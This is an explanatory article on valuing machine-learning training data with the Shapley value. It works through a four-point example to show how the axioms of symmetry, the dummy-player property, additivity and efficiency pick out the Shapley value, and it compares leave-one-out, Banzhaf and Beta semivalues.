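# The Shapley axioms as tests of data valuation, and which approximations break them

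## What is a data valuation, and how does the Shapley value compute one?

A data valuation is a rule that assigns a number to each training point, document or dataset for its contribution to a machine-learning model's performance. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Machine-learning researchers favor it largely because it satisfies a few axioms, or requirements for a fair division, including symmetry, the dummy-player property and additivity. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for all but tiny datasets, so people use approximations, which can break axioms that the exact value satisfies.

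### What the numbers are for

The most obvious reason to value data is to divide money among the people who supplied it. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a data market that they were building with a large US hospital. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and somebody has to decide how much of each payment goes to each patient. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of retailers who pool browsing and purchase records to build better advertising models, and who face the same question about whole datasets. In AI search, the contributors are publishers and reviewers. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) proposes paying for each source document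 according to what it added, because readers who get a finished summary may no longer visit the pages behind it. Licensing deals mostly reach the big publishers. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (Open Future, 2026), a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation on copyright, argues that individual licences cannot reach most of the content on which developers train. It proposes a collective scheme instead, which would still need a rule for dividing the money.

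Values also help to find bad data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took three training sets that contained wrong labels (600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset, and 100 of 1,000 images in each of the other two). When they inspected the points from the lowest Shapley value upwards, they found the mislabelled ones early. They also tested leave-one-out, which values a point by the performance lost when only that point is removed from the full dataset. On two of the three models, it found the bad labels about as fast as random inspection. At a much larger scale, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, used a variant of the Shapley value designed for language models and got negative values for about 16% of the Pile, a text collection that had already been curated several times. Removing the negatively valued data made training faster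 and produced a better model.

A third use is deciding what data to collect next. Ghorbani and Zou computed values for 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and fitted a second model to predict a patient's value from their record. They used the predictions to choose from 2,000 new candidates. Adding patients in order of predicted value improved disease prediction more than adding them at random.

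Cleaning a dataset and choosing what data to collect mostly require a decent ranking of the data. Paying contributors requires accurate values, because an error in any one value moves money from one contributor to another. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, and thought the method was more useful for understanding a dataset.

### Training as a cooperative game

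A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that assigns each subset of them a number measuring what that group can achieve without the others. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes the many kinds of players that machine-learning researchers have used, including input features and models in an ensemble. In data valuation, the players are the units being valued, which may be single training points, documents, datasets or clients that hold their own data. Tamine and colleagues treat valuing points as the special case of dataset valuation in which every owner has exactly one point, and the same formulas apply to both.

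The number v(S) is the utility of the subset S. For training data, the learning algorithm runs on S alone, and the resulting model is scored on held-out test data. For documents used to write a summary, a language model writes the summary from S alone and a judge rates it. Utility here is the score minus the score with no data, so v(∅) = 0. If an untrained classifier is right 50% of the time and one trained on S is right 62% of the time, v(S) is 12 percentage points.

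So a data point has a value only relative to the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training data, as Ghorbani and Zou point out. A patient's record may be more valuable for training a logistic regression than for training a neural network, and its value should change if the task is to predict the age at which heart disease begins instead of whether it occurs.

The Shapley value requires v to be a function that assigns one number to each subset, but training and text generation are partly random, so running the same subset twice can give two scores. The game isn't defined until we choose how to settle on one score per subset. Ye and Yoganarasimhan faced this problem with summaries of Amazon reviews, where they attributed about 53% of the variance to writing the summary and about 47% to rating it. To compare methods, they generated one summary per subset, averaged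 four ratings of it, and used that average as v(S) throughout.

### The Shapley value of four data points

In an example dataset of four points, a and b are duplicates, c complements them, and d is useless. The table gives the utility of all sixteen subsets.

| Subset | Utility without d | Utility with d added |
|---|---|---|
| no other points | 0 | 0 |
| a | 6 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 6 |
| a, b | 6 | 6 |
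| c | 3 | 3 |
| a, c | 12 | 12 |
| b, c | 12 | 12 |
| a, b, c | 12 | 12 |

Points a and b are copies, so the second adds nothing to the first and together they are still worth 6. Points a and c are worth 12 together, which is more than the sum of their separate values (6 + 3 = 9).

The marginal contribution of player i to a subset S is the change in utility when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Point a adds 6 to the empty set, 9 to {c}, and 0 to any subset that already contains b. A valuation has to reduce these contributions to one number.

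Leave-one-out uses a single entry, the point's contribution when added to all the others. Removing a from the full dataset doesn't change the utility because b is still there, so a gets 0, and b gets 0 for the same reason. Point c gets 12 − 6 = 6, and d gets 0. The duplicates get the same value as the useless point, and half of the total utility of 12 isn't assigned to any point. Ye and Yoganarasimhan make the same objection with two identical good documents and one empty one, where a platform that relied on these values would discard both good documents. Here, deleting every point with a leave-one-out value of 0 would leave only c, and the utility would fall from 12 to 3.

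The Shapley value uses the whole list. Suppose the players join one at a time in some order, and each receives the change in utility at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all n! orders of the n players:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here π runs over the orders, and the set P in the formula contains the players who come before i in the order π.

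Four players can join in 24 orders. Since d adds 0 wherever it joins and doesn't change anyone else's contribution, we only need to go through the six orders of a, b and c, each of which stands for four of the 24.

| Joining order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a, c, b | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| c, a, b | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 9 | 3 |
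| Sum | 21 | 21 | 30 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

The values are 3.5 for a, 3.5 for b, 5 for c and 0 for d. They must sum to 12, the utility of the full dataset, because the contributions in every row are the successive steps from 0 to 12. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Of the two copies, a and b, only the one that joins first adds any utility, and a comes before b in exactly half of the orders, so their values are equal. Point c gets less than its leave-one-out value of 6 because it arrives first in a third of the orders, when it adds only 3.

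The second form of the formula goes through subsets instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

N is the set of all players and |S| is the size of S. The two forms agree because many orders put the same set S of players ahead of i. The players in S can be arranged in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − 1 − |S|)! ways. Dividing the product by n!, the total number of orders, gives the weight in the formula.

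With four players the weight is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each of the three subsets of size one, 1/12 for each of the three subsets of size two, and 1/4 for the single subset of size three. For point a the sum runs as follows:

- Joining the empty set, a adds 6. Weighted: 6/4 = 1.5.
- Joining b, c or d alone, a adds 0, 9 and 6. Weighted: 15/12 = 1.25.
- Joining {b, c}, {b, d} or {c, d}, a adds 0, 0 and 9. Weighted: 9/12 = 0.75.
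- Joining {b, c, d}, a adds 0.

The total is 3.5 again. The subsets of each size have a total weight of 1/4, however many there are. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the formula, "at random" means first drawing a size, with all sizes equally likely, then drawing a subset of that size.

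The example also shows that a point's value depends on the other points in the dataset. If b had never been included, a would add 6 when it came before c and 9 when it came after, so its Shapley value would be 7.5 instead of 3.5, even though a itself is unchanged. A value can also be negative, when a player lowers the score more than it raises it. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data of 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative. They suspected that its patients differed from the general population, because older age strongly predicted the disease overall, but in the Nottingham data patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

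### What exact values cost

The table for four points needed fifteen utilities besides that of the empty set. A set of n players has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, so each extra player roughly doubles the work. Twenty points have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and if training a model took one second, the whole table would take twelve days. For forty points it would take about 35,000 years. For the 1,000 patients in Ghorbani and Zou's study, the number of subsets has 302 digits. Switching between the two forms of the formula does not reduce the work, because the orders pass through the same subsets.

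A single utility can also take a lot of computation. For a large language model, each entry in the table requires a full training run, and Wang and colleagues regard repeated retraining as infeasible at that scale. Summaries take less computation, since the model stays fixed and only the documents given to it change, but the cost still adds up. Ye and Yoganarasimhan valued eight reviews per query, which required one summary and four ratings for each of 255 subsets and cost about $1.30 per query with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They calculated that this would cost Perplexity, an AI search company with some 400 million queries a month, over $520 million monthly. A small open model would reduce that to about $8.3 million a month, still roughly the company's entire revenue in March 2025. Falling prices change these figures quickly, but each added document still doubles the number of subsets, so a model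 a thousand times cheaper makes room for only about ten more documents.

No known algorithm avoids the enumeration in general. *Local Shapley* (2026) cites the result that computing even one player's value in an arbitrary cooperative game is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Games with special structure can be much easier. Tamine and colleagues study one such case, in which the utility varies smoothly with the pooled distribution of the data and the other owners are random draws from one population. As the number of owners grows, a given owner's Shapley value approaches an expression with no sum over subsets: the size of the owner's dataset, times a measure of how usefully it differs from everyone else's, times a factor that shrinks as more owners join. This approximation is for large populations, and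 its error shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of owners. For a trained network and a particular few thousand points, people estimate the values, usually by averaging over a random sample of joining orders.

### From 1953 to training data

The Shapley value was in use long before anyone applied it to training sets. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models. Machine-learning researchers first applied it mainly to input features, to select them or explain a model's predictions. Some earlier work used it to price personal data, but according to Jia and colleagues, that work covered only stylised cases in which the utility was simple enough for the values to have a closed formula.

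Two papers in 2019 applied the Shapley value to real learning algorithms. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia et al., AISTATS 2019) dealt mostly with reducing computation, and offered estimators that need far fewer trained models than enumeration does. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, ICML 2019) reported the experiments on wrong labels and patient recruitment. Both teams justified the Shapley value by listing properties that a fair valuation should have and citing the theorem that only one formula has them all. Jia and colleagues included efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the utility of the full dataset, while Ghorbani and Zou left it out and accepted a formula with an arbitrary constant in front.

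## What do symmetry, the dummy-player property and additivity require?

Symmetry, the dummy-player property and additivity constrain the rule that turns utilities into values. Symmetry and the dummy-player property concern what players contribute within one game, while additivity relates the same players' values under different utilities. All three depend on the data only through the utilities, so a record's content, owner and collection cost matter only if they change a utility.

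### Symmetry

A valuation φ is symmetric if two players that add the same amount to every subset containing neither always receive equal values:

$$\text{if } v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S\cup\{j\}) \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}, \text{ then } \phi_i=\phi_j$$

Points a and b in the four-point example meet the condition. The subsets that contain neither point are ∅, {c}, {d} and {c, d}, and adding either a or b to them gives utilities of 6, 12, 6 and 12, respectively. A symmetric rule must therefore value a and b equally, but symmetry does not determine the amount. The Shapley value assigns 3.5 to each point, while leave-one-out assigns 0 to each.

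Exact copies are always symmetric if the utility depends only on which data the subset contains, because adding either copy to S gives the same training set. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) notes that learning algorithms often assume the order of the data doesn't matter, so a point's value should not depend on its position in the dataset.

Points that look different can be symmetric too. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) gives an exact formula for the Shapley value in nearest-neighbour classification, where a model labels a test point by looking at the K training points most similar to it. With K = 1 and a single test point, two training points are symmetric if they have the same label and are next to each other when the training points are sorted by distance from the test point. They might be photos of a beagle and a poodle, both labelled "dog". If S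 contains a closer point, adding either photo leaves the prediction unchanged. If it doesn't, whichever photo is added becomes the nearest point, and the prediction is "dog" either way. Two nearly identical photos with different labels are not symmetric. With a whole test set, the beagle and the poodle are symmetric only if they add equal amounts to the total score for every subset.

The usual argument for symmetry is impartiality. Jia and colleagues require that contributors' names play no role and that a value depend only on how the utility changes when the contributor's data is present. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) builds this into its definition by requiring that the values move with the names if we rename the players. That version implies the one above, because swapping the names of a and b leaves every utility unchanged, so the values must also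 stay the same. This equality is narrow, since two clinics whose records improve the model equally must receive equal values even if one spent ten times as much collecting them.

The axiom doesn't cover players whose effects are only nearly equal. A rule could give very different values to two points that differ by a hair and still be symmetric. The Shapley value avoids this, as a formula from Jia and colleagues shows:

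$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|S|}}$$

The weights sum to one, so the difference between two Shapley values is a weighted average of the gaps in utility and can't exceed the largest gap. For a and c, the gap is 3 when S is ∅ or {d}, and −6 when S is {b} or {b, d}. Each pair of subsets has a total weight of one half, which gives −1.5, the difference between 3.5 and 5. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, prove a related result for a point's average Shapley value over datasets drawn at random from one distribution. If replacing one point with another changes the utility at most in proportion to the distance between them, their values also differ at most in proportion to that distance.

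### Null players and dummy players

A null player adds nothing to any subset, and the null-player property requires its value to be zero. A dummy player adds the same fixed amount k to every subset, and the dummy-player property requires its value to be k:

$$\text{if } v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)+k \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}, \text{ then } \phi_i=k$$

Setting S = ∅ gives k = v({i}), so a dummy player must receive what it earns alone. A null player is a dummy player with k = 0.

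In the four-point example, d is null. Suppose a fifth point, e, is the only training example of a rare class. The model learns that class from e alone, and e affects no other predictions, so we can assume that adding e raises the utility by 2 whatever else is in the training set. The dummy-player property then requires e to have a value of 2. The null-player property doesn't constrain e's value, because it covers only points that never change the utility.

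Machine-learning papers often use "dummy" for both conditions. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) uses the heading "Dummy Player" for the condition with zero, and *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "dummy axiom". *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) uses the general condition with a constant. In the original 2019 statement by Jia and colleagues, the formula for null players omits the subtraction. As printed, it applies only if every subset containing the player has a utility of zero, which would exclude d, since {a, d} has a utility of 6. Their wording makes clear that they mean zero marginal contributions.

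The difference matters for the scale of the values. If we doubled every Shapley value in the five-point dataset, d would still get 0, but e would get 4 instead of 2. Doubling therefore breaks the dummy-player property but preserves the null-player property, symmetry and additivity. Ghorbani and Zou require only the null-player property, so their conditions leave an arbitrary constant in their formula.

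*DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023), a paper on valuing data that its owners may later withdraw, justifies the dummy-player property with a condition from John Milnor. A player's value should lie between its smallest and largest marginal contributions, because a value below the smallest clearly underrates the player and one above the largest overrates it. Point a, for example, adds between 0 and 9 and has a Shapley value of 3.5, while point c adds between 3 and 6 and has a value of 5. A dummy player's smallest and largest contributions are equal, so the condition allows only one value.

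Exact null players are rare in real training because a null point must change nothing when added to any subset of the other data, including very small subsets, where almost any point makes a difference. In Jia's nearest-neighbour formula with K = 1, the training point farthest from a test point can't affect the prediction if any other training data is present. But if its label is correct, it predicts correctly when it is the only training point, which gives it a Shapley value of 1/n, or 0.001 in a set of 1,000 points. If its label is wrong, it adds nothing even alone and is null for that test point. To be null for the whole test set, its effects on all the test points would have to be zero or cancel out in every subset.

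Randomness in training is another reason. A neural network trained with one more example usually goes through the data in a different order, so its score can shift even if the example is worthless. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) treats these shifts in score as a central problem for data valuation. The choice of score also matters. On a test set of 100 points, accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point, so a training point that slightly shifts the model's probabilities may leave accuracy unchanged, while a loss computed from those probabilities would change.

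The players certain to be null are those without data. Tian and colleagues give the example of an empty data source, and they also treat an owner who has withdrawn as a null player in the remaining game.

### Additivity

If v and w are two utilities for the same players, their sum assigns v(S) + w(S) to each subset S. A valuation is additive if, for every player,

$$\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$$

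Additivity restricts how values behave when we add up scores. It doesn't assume that the data points contribute independently. The Shapley value is additive even though points a and c are worth more together than separately.

For data, additivity applies most directly to the test set. Ghorbani and Zou point out that most performance scores are sums of the losses on individual test points, negated so that a lower loss gives a better score. Each test point then defines its own utility, so a training point has a separate value for predicting each test point. Additivity requires these values to sum to the training point's value for the whole test set.

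Suppose the utility in the four-point example counts extra correct answers on a test with two topics. On the first topic, the model gets 6 more answers right whenever it has trained on a or b. On the second topic, it gets 3 more right with c alone, 6 more with c and at least one of a and b, and none without c. Adding the two topics gives the original utility for every subset. The Shapley values are as follows:

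| Point | First topic | Second topic | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| b | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Point c is a null player for the first topic, although it has the highest value overall.

Ghorbani and Zou present additivity as something we would simply expect. If a point contributes one amount to one prediction and another to a second, its contribution to both is the sum. Jia and colleagues consider data that serves several applications, and argue that additivity allows the values for each application to be computed separately, which makes the calculation more transparent and easier to decentralise. This argument is more about convenience than fairness, but additivity can also be defended as fair, because without it a contributor's total payment could depend on whether the buyer settles one account for the whole test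 or a separate account for each topic.

Additivity makes values much easier to compute. Jia's method for nearest-neighbour classifiers computes exact values for one test point by sorting the training data, then adds up the results over the test set. In an experiment with 1.5 million training images, this took a few seconds per test image on a single processor. Tamine and colleagues describe a developer who scores a language model on a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. They use linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity under which multiplying a utility by a constant multiplies the values by it too. The developer can compute the values for helpfulness and for harmlessness once, then reweight them to get the values for any other mix without training more models.

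### Scores that do not split over test points

A score decomposes over the test set if it is a sum of terms, each computed from a single test point. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022) defines decomposable losses this way. Total loss and accuracy both qualify. Wu and colleagues write accuracy as the average, over test points, of a term that is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Using an average instead of a sum only divides all the values by the number of test points.

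The F1 score does not decompose. It measures how well a model finds the members of one class, called the positives, and equals

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP is the number of positives the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positives it misses. The denominator depends on the model's predictions for the whole test set, so a test point has no fixed share of the score. *Optimal Decision-Theoretic Classification Using Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics* (2015) uses scores of this family as its example of metrics that don't separate into a sum over instances.

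One argument for additivity holds for accuracy but not for F1. Tian and colleagues say that if we merge several validation sets of equal size, a point's value on the merged set should equal the average of its values on the separate sets. Suppose one set contains one positive and two negatives, all classified correctly, and another contains three positives, all missed. The F1 scores are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. On the merged set, TP is 1, FP is 0 and FN is 3, so F1 is 0.4. Accuracy is also 1 and 0 on the two sets, but on the merged set it is 0.5, which equals the average.

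AUC, another common score, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, so it is an average over all positive–negative pairs of test points. Under an additive valuation, a training point's value for AUC is therefore the average of its values for the model's correct ranking of each pair. This holds even though, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) stresses, AUC depends on pairs of test points and is not additive over separate parts of the data.

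F1 has no such list of pairs, but additivity still applies whenever F1 is one part of a sum. If a company adds the F1 score on one task to the F1 score on another, the values add up too. The same holds for macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of several classes, as Tamine and colleagues show. An additive rule still satisfies the axiom when a score doesn't decompose over test points, but we can't trace a value back to individual test points.

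Additivity also doesn't make the values under F1 resemble the values under accuracy. Tamine and colleagues estimated Shapley values under both scores for eight public datasets and compared the two rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 0.95 for a breast cancer dataset, but −0.19 for a dataset of Titanic passengers and −0.47 for a dataset of credit records.

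### Three rules that each fail one axiom

None of the three axioms follows from the other two, because for each one a simple rule breaks it on the four-point example but satisfies the other two in every game. All three rules distribute the example's full utility of 12, so efficiency doesn't distinguish them.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Axiom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Dummy-player property |
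| One fixed order (a, c, b, d) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Symmetry |
| Equal split after paying dummies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Additivity |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 | None |

**Equal split** divides the utility of the full dataset by the number of points. It treats symmetric points equally because it treats all points equally, and it is additive because adding two utilities adds their totals. But it violates the dummy-player property, because d contributes nothing and still gets 3, a quarter of the total. The dummy-player property guarantees a value of zero for an empty data source. Tian and colleagues attribute that guarantee to linearity, but equal split is linear and doesn't provide it.

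A rule that uses **one fixed order** gives each point its marginal contribution when the points join in the order a, c, b, d. Points a and c add 6 each, and b and d add nothing. A dummy player gets its fixed amount wherever it is in the order, and the rule is additive because each amount is a difference between two utilities. The rule fails symmetry because a gets 6 for joining before its copy b, which gets 0. The Shapley value removes this advantage by averaging over all the orders.

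**Equal split after paying dummies** gives every dummy player its fixed amount and divides the rest equally among the other players. Here d is the only dummy player, so a, b and c get 4 each. When the rule is applied to each test topic separately, a and b get 3 each on the first topic, where c and d are null, and a, b and c get 2 each on the second, where only d is null. The sums are 5 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c, instead of 4 each. The owner of c would receive twice as much from a buyer who pays for the whole test as from one who pays for each topic separately.

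Splitting the total equally among the non-null points would produce the same values in this example. That simpler rule satisfies the null-player property but not the dummy-player property, because two independent points that add 2 and 4 would get 3 each.

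## Do the three axioms single out the Shapley value?

The three axioms do not single out the Shapley value, because leave-one-out satisfies them too. In the four-point example, leave-one-out gives 0, 0, 6 and 0, while the Shapley values are 3.5, 3.5, 5 and 0. If we add efficiency, the requirement that the values sum to the utility of the full dataset, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms.

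Leave-one-out gives each player v(N) − v(N∖{i}), and checking the axioms takes a few lines:

- A dummy player adds k to every subset, including N∖{i}, so its value is k.
- If i and j add the same amount to every subset containing neither, they add the same amount to S = N∖{i, j}. The dataset without j is S ∪ {i} and the dataset without i is S ∪ {j}. These have the same utility, so i and j get the same value.
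- Each value is a difference between two utilities, so adding two utility functions adds the values.

This contradicts one of the two papers that brought the Shapley value to data valuation. Ghorbani and Zou state as a proposition that any valuation with the null-player property, symmetry and additivity must be a constant multiple of the Shapley value, and they write that leave-one-out does not meet these conditions. Both statements are false, since no constant turns 3.5 into 0 and 5 into 6. Their argument that only the Shapley value is equitable depends on the proposition, though their experiments don't.

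The mistake seems to come from how Ghorbani and Zou use Shapley's theorem. They describe his scheme as the unique way to divide the utility of the full dataset among the players, and treat his conditions as equivalent to their three. But their three don't include efficiency, the requirement that the values sum to the full utility. Shapley's 1953 paper also has three axioms, but one of them contains both efficiency and the null-player property. It concerns carriers, which are sets that include every player who ever changes the utility, and it requires the values of a carrier's members to sum to the full utility. In the four-point example, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d} are both carriers. The values of a, b and c must therefore sum to 12, and so must the values of all four points, which leaves 0 for d. Ghorbani and Zou kept only the null-player property. If they had also kept efficiency, the constant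 in their formula would have to be 1/n instead of being arbitrary.

Zou's later papers include the missing axiom, efficiency. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the Shapley value's uniqueness to symmetry, the null-player property, additivity and efficiency. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, list leave-one-out among the rules that satisfy every axiom except efficiency, which reverses the 2019 statement about leave-one-out. Three axioms would be enough if a paper defined a "value" as a division of the full utility, but recent papers don't rely on this definition. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) and *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) both list efficiency as a separate axiom.

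### Why four axioms leave only one rule

The uniqueness proof breaks a utility into simple pieces, called unanimity games, for which the axioms allow only one valuation. For a non-empty set T of players, the unanimity game u_T assigns a utility of 1 to every subset that contains all of T, and 0 to every other subset. For example, two companies play such a game if one holds a set of medical images, the other holds the diagnoses, and neither part is useful alone.

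Every utility is a sum of multiples of unanimity games:

$$v=\sum_{T\neq\varnothing} c_T\,u_T$$

We can find the coefficients by going from small sets to large ones. The coefficient of T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. In the four-point example, single points have their own utilities as coefficients: 6 for a, 6 for b and 3 for c. The pair {a, b} gets 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, because the duplicates overlap completely. The pairs {a, c} and {b, c} each get 12 − 6 − 3 = 3, because c complements a and b. The coefficients so far sum to 15, but a, b and c together have a utility of 12, so {a, b, c} gets −3. Every set containing d gets 0. The result is

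$$v=6u_a+6u_b-6u_{ab}+3u_c+3u_{ac}+3u_{bc}-3u_{abc}$$

In a single piece such as −6u_ab, points c and d never change the utility, so the null-player property gives them 0. Points a and b are symmetric, so they get equal amounts. Efficiency requires the amounts to sum to −6, so each gets −3. By the same reasoning, the members of T share the coefficient equally in every piece, and the other points get 0. By additivity, each point's value is the sum of its amounts across the pieces.

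| Piece | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6u_a | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6u_b | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −6u_ab | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3u_c | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3u_ac | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3u_bc | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −3u_abc | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |

The axioms determined the values at every step, so at most one rule can satisfy all four. The Shapley value satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does. The proof needs only the null-player property, and the stronger dummy-player property then follows.

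The proof applies the axioms to utilities such as −6u_ab, in which two points are harmless separately but very harmful together. Someone could object that no learning algorithm would produce such a utility, and accept the axioms only for realistic ones. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that to fix the values for one game v, it is enough to assume the axioms for v's subgames, in which we ignore some of the players, and for the sums and differences of these subgames. This family is much smaller than the set of all utilities, but it can still include differences that no training run would produce.

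### What is left without efficiency

Without efficiency, most of the proof still works. Players outside T still get 0 from u_T, and members of T still get equal amounts, but the remaining axioms don't determine how much. If the rule is linear, each member gets some fixed multiple of the coefficient of u_T.

That amount depends only on the number of players in T. In the game u_ac + u_bc, points a and b are symmetric, so they get the same value. Point a gets its value entirely from u_ac and b entirely from u_bc, so a member of {a, c} must get as much as a member of {b, c}. We can reach any other set of the same size by swapping one player at a time. A linear and symmetric rule with the null-player property is therefore completely described by n numbers, r₁ to r_n, where r_t is what each member of a set of t players gets from that set's unanimity game.

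The dummy-player property sets r₁ to 1, because in the game u_a, adding point a to any subset without it raises that subset's value by 1. It leaves the other n − 1 numbers free, and the null-player property leaves even r₁ free. Efficiency fixes all n numbers by setting r_t to 1/t.

The table shows the numbers for the Shapley value, leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and Beta(16,1). The Banzhaf value is a player's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other players, with the same weight for every subset. Beta(16,1), one of the rules that Kwon and Zou propose, gives most of its weight to small subsets.

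| Rule | r₁, r₂, r₃ | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Banzhaf | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 0 | 12.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Beta(16,1) | 1, 1/17, 1/153 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 3.33 | 0 | 14.94 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ here only because of the term −3u_abc, for which the Shapley value deducts 1 from each of a, b and c, while the Banzhaf value deducts 0.75.

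Some choices of these numbers give unreasonable rules. Suppose we value each point at twice its leave-one-out value, minus the utility of that point alone. A dummy player gets 2k − k = k, and the rule is also symmetric and linear. But point a gets −6, and adding a never lowers the utility. Game theorists exclude such rules with monotonicity, which requires that no player get a negative value if adding players never lowers the utility.

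With monotonicity, the remaining rules have a simple form. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved that a rule for a fixed set of n players is linear, symmetric and monotonic and has the dummy-player property exactly when it can be written as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

with weights that are never negative and sum to 1 over all the subsets S. They call these rules semivalues. Their theorem replaces the dummy-player property with a slightly weaker condition, which covers only games in which every player is a dummy player. Kwon and Zou state a version without monotonicity, so their weights can be negative, and what they label the "null player" axiom is actually the dummy-player property. Their weights sum to 1 only because of this stronger condition.

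Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, dropped symmetry as well. Linearity, monotonicity and the dummy-player property alone lead to what Weber called probabilistic values, which are also weighted averages of marginal contributions, but with weights that can differ from one player to another. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* lays out how the families relate:

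| Added to linearity, monotonicity and the dummy-player property | Resulting rules |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Probabilistic values |
| Symmetry | Semivalues |
| Efficiency | Random-order values |
| Symmetry and efficiency | The Shapley value |

A random-order value averages each player's marginal contributions over joining orders, and some orders can be more likely than others. The rule with one fixed order, which gave 6 to a and 0 to its copy b, is an extreme case. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* uses random-order values for cases in which some players should have priority over others.

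Dubey and colleagues proved that if a semivalue must work consistently for datasets of every size, so that adding a null player doesn't change anyone else's value, its weights must come from a single probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. To value point i, we draw a number t from this distribution, include each of the other points with probability t, and record how much i adds. The semivalue is the average contribution over many draws. If t is always 1, all the other points are present and we get leave-one-out. If t is always 1/2, every subset is equally likely and we get the Banzhaf value. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, we get the Shapley value, which is the only efficient semivalue.

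### Choosing weights for noisy data

Kwon and Zou argue that data valuation doesn't need efficiency. If we multiply every Shapley value by the same positive constant, the values no longer sum to the full utility, but the same points still rank lowest. This shows that the scale of the values doesn't matter for finding bad data, but it doesn't justify replacing the Shapley value with any other semivalue, because another semivalue can also change the ranking. In the four-point example, the Shapley value ranks c above a and b, while Beta(16,1) ranks c below them.

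The rules disagree because c adds 3 less than a to the empty set, but on average 1.5 more than a to subsets of size one, and 6 more to {b, d}. Rules that give more weight to small subsets therefore favour a. A formula in *Data Banzhaf* for the difference between two semivalues implies that semivalues can rank two points differently only if one point adds more on average at some subset sizes and the other adds more at other sizes.

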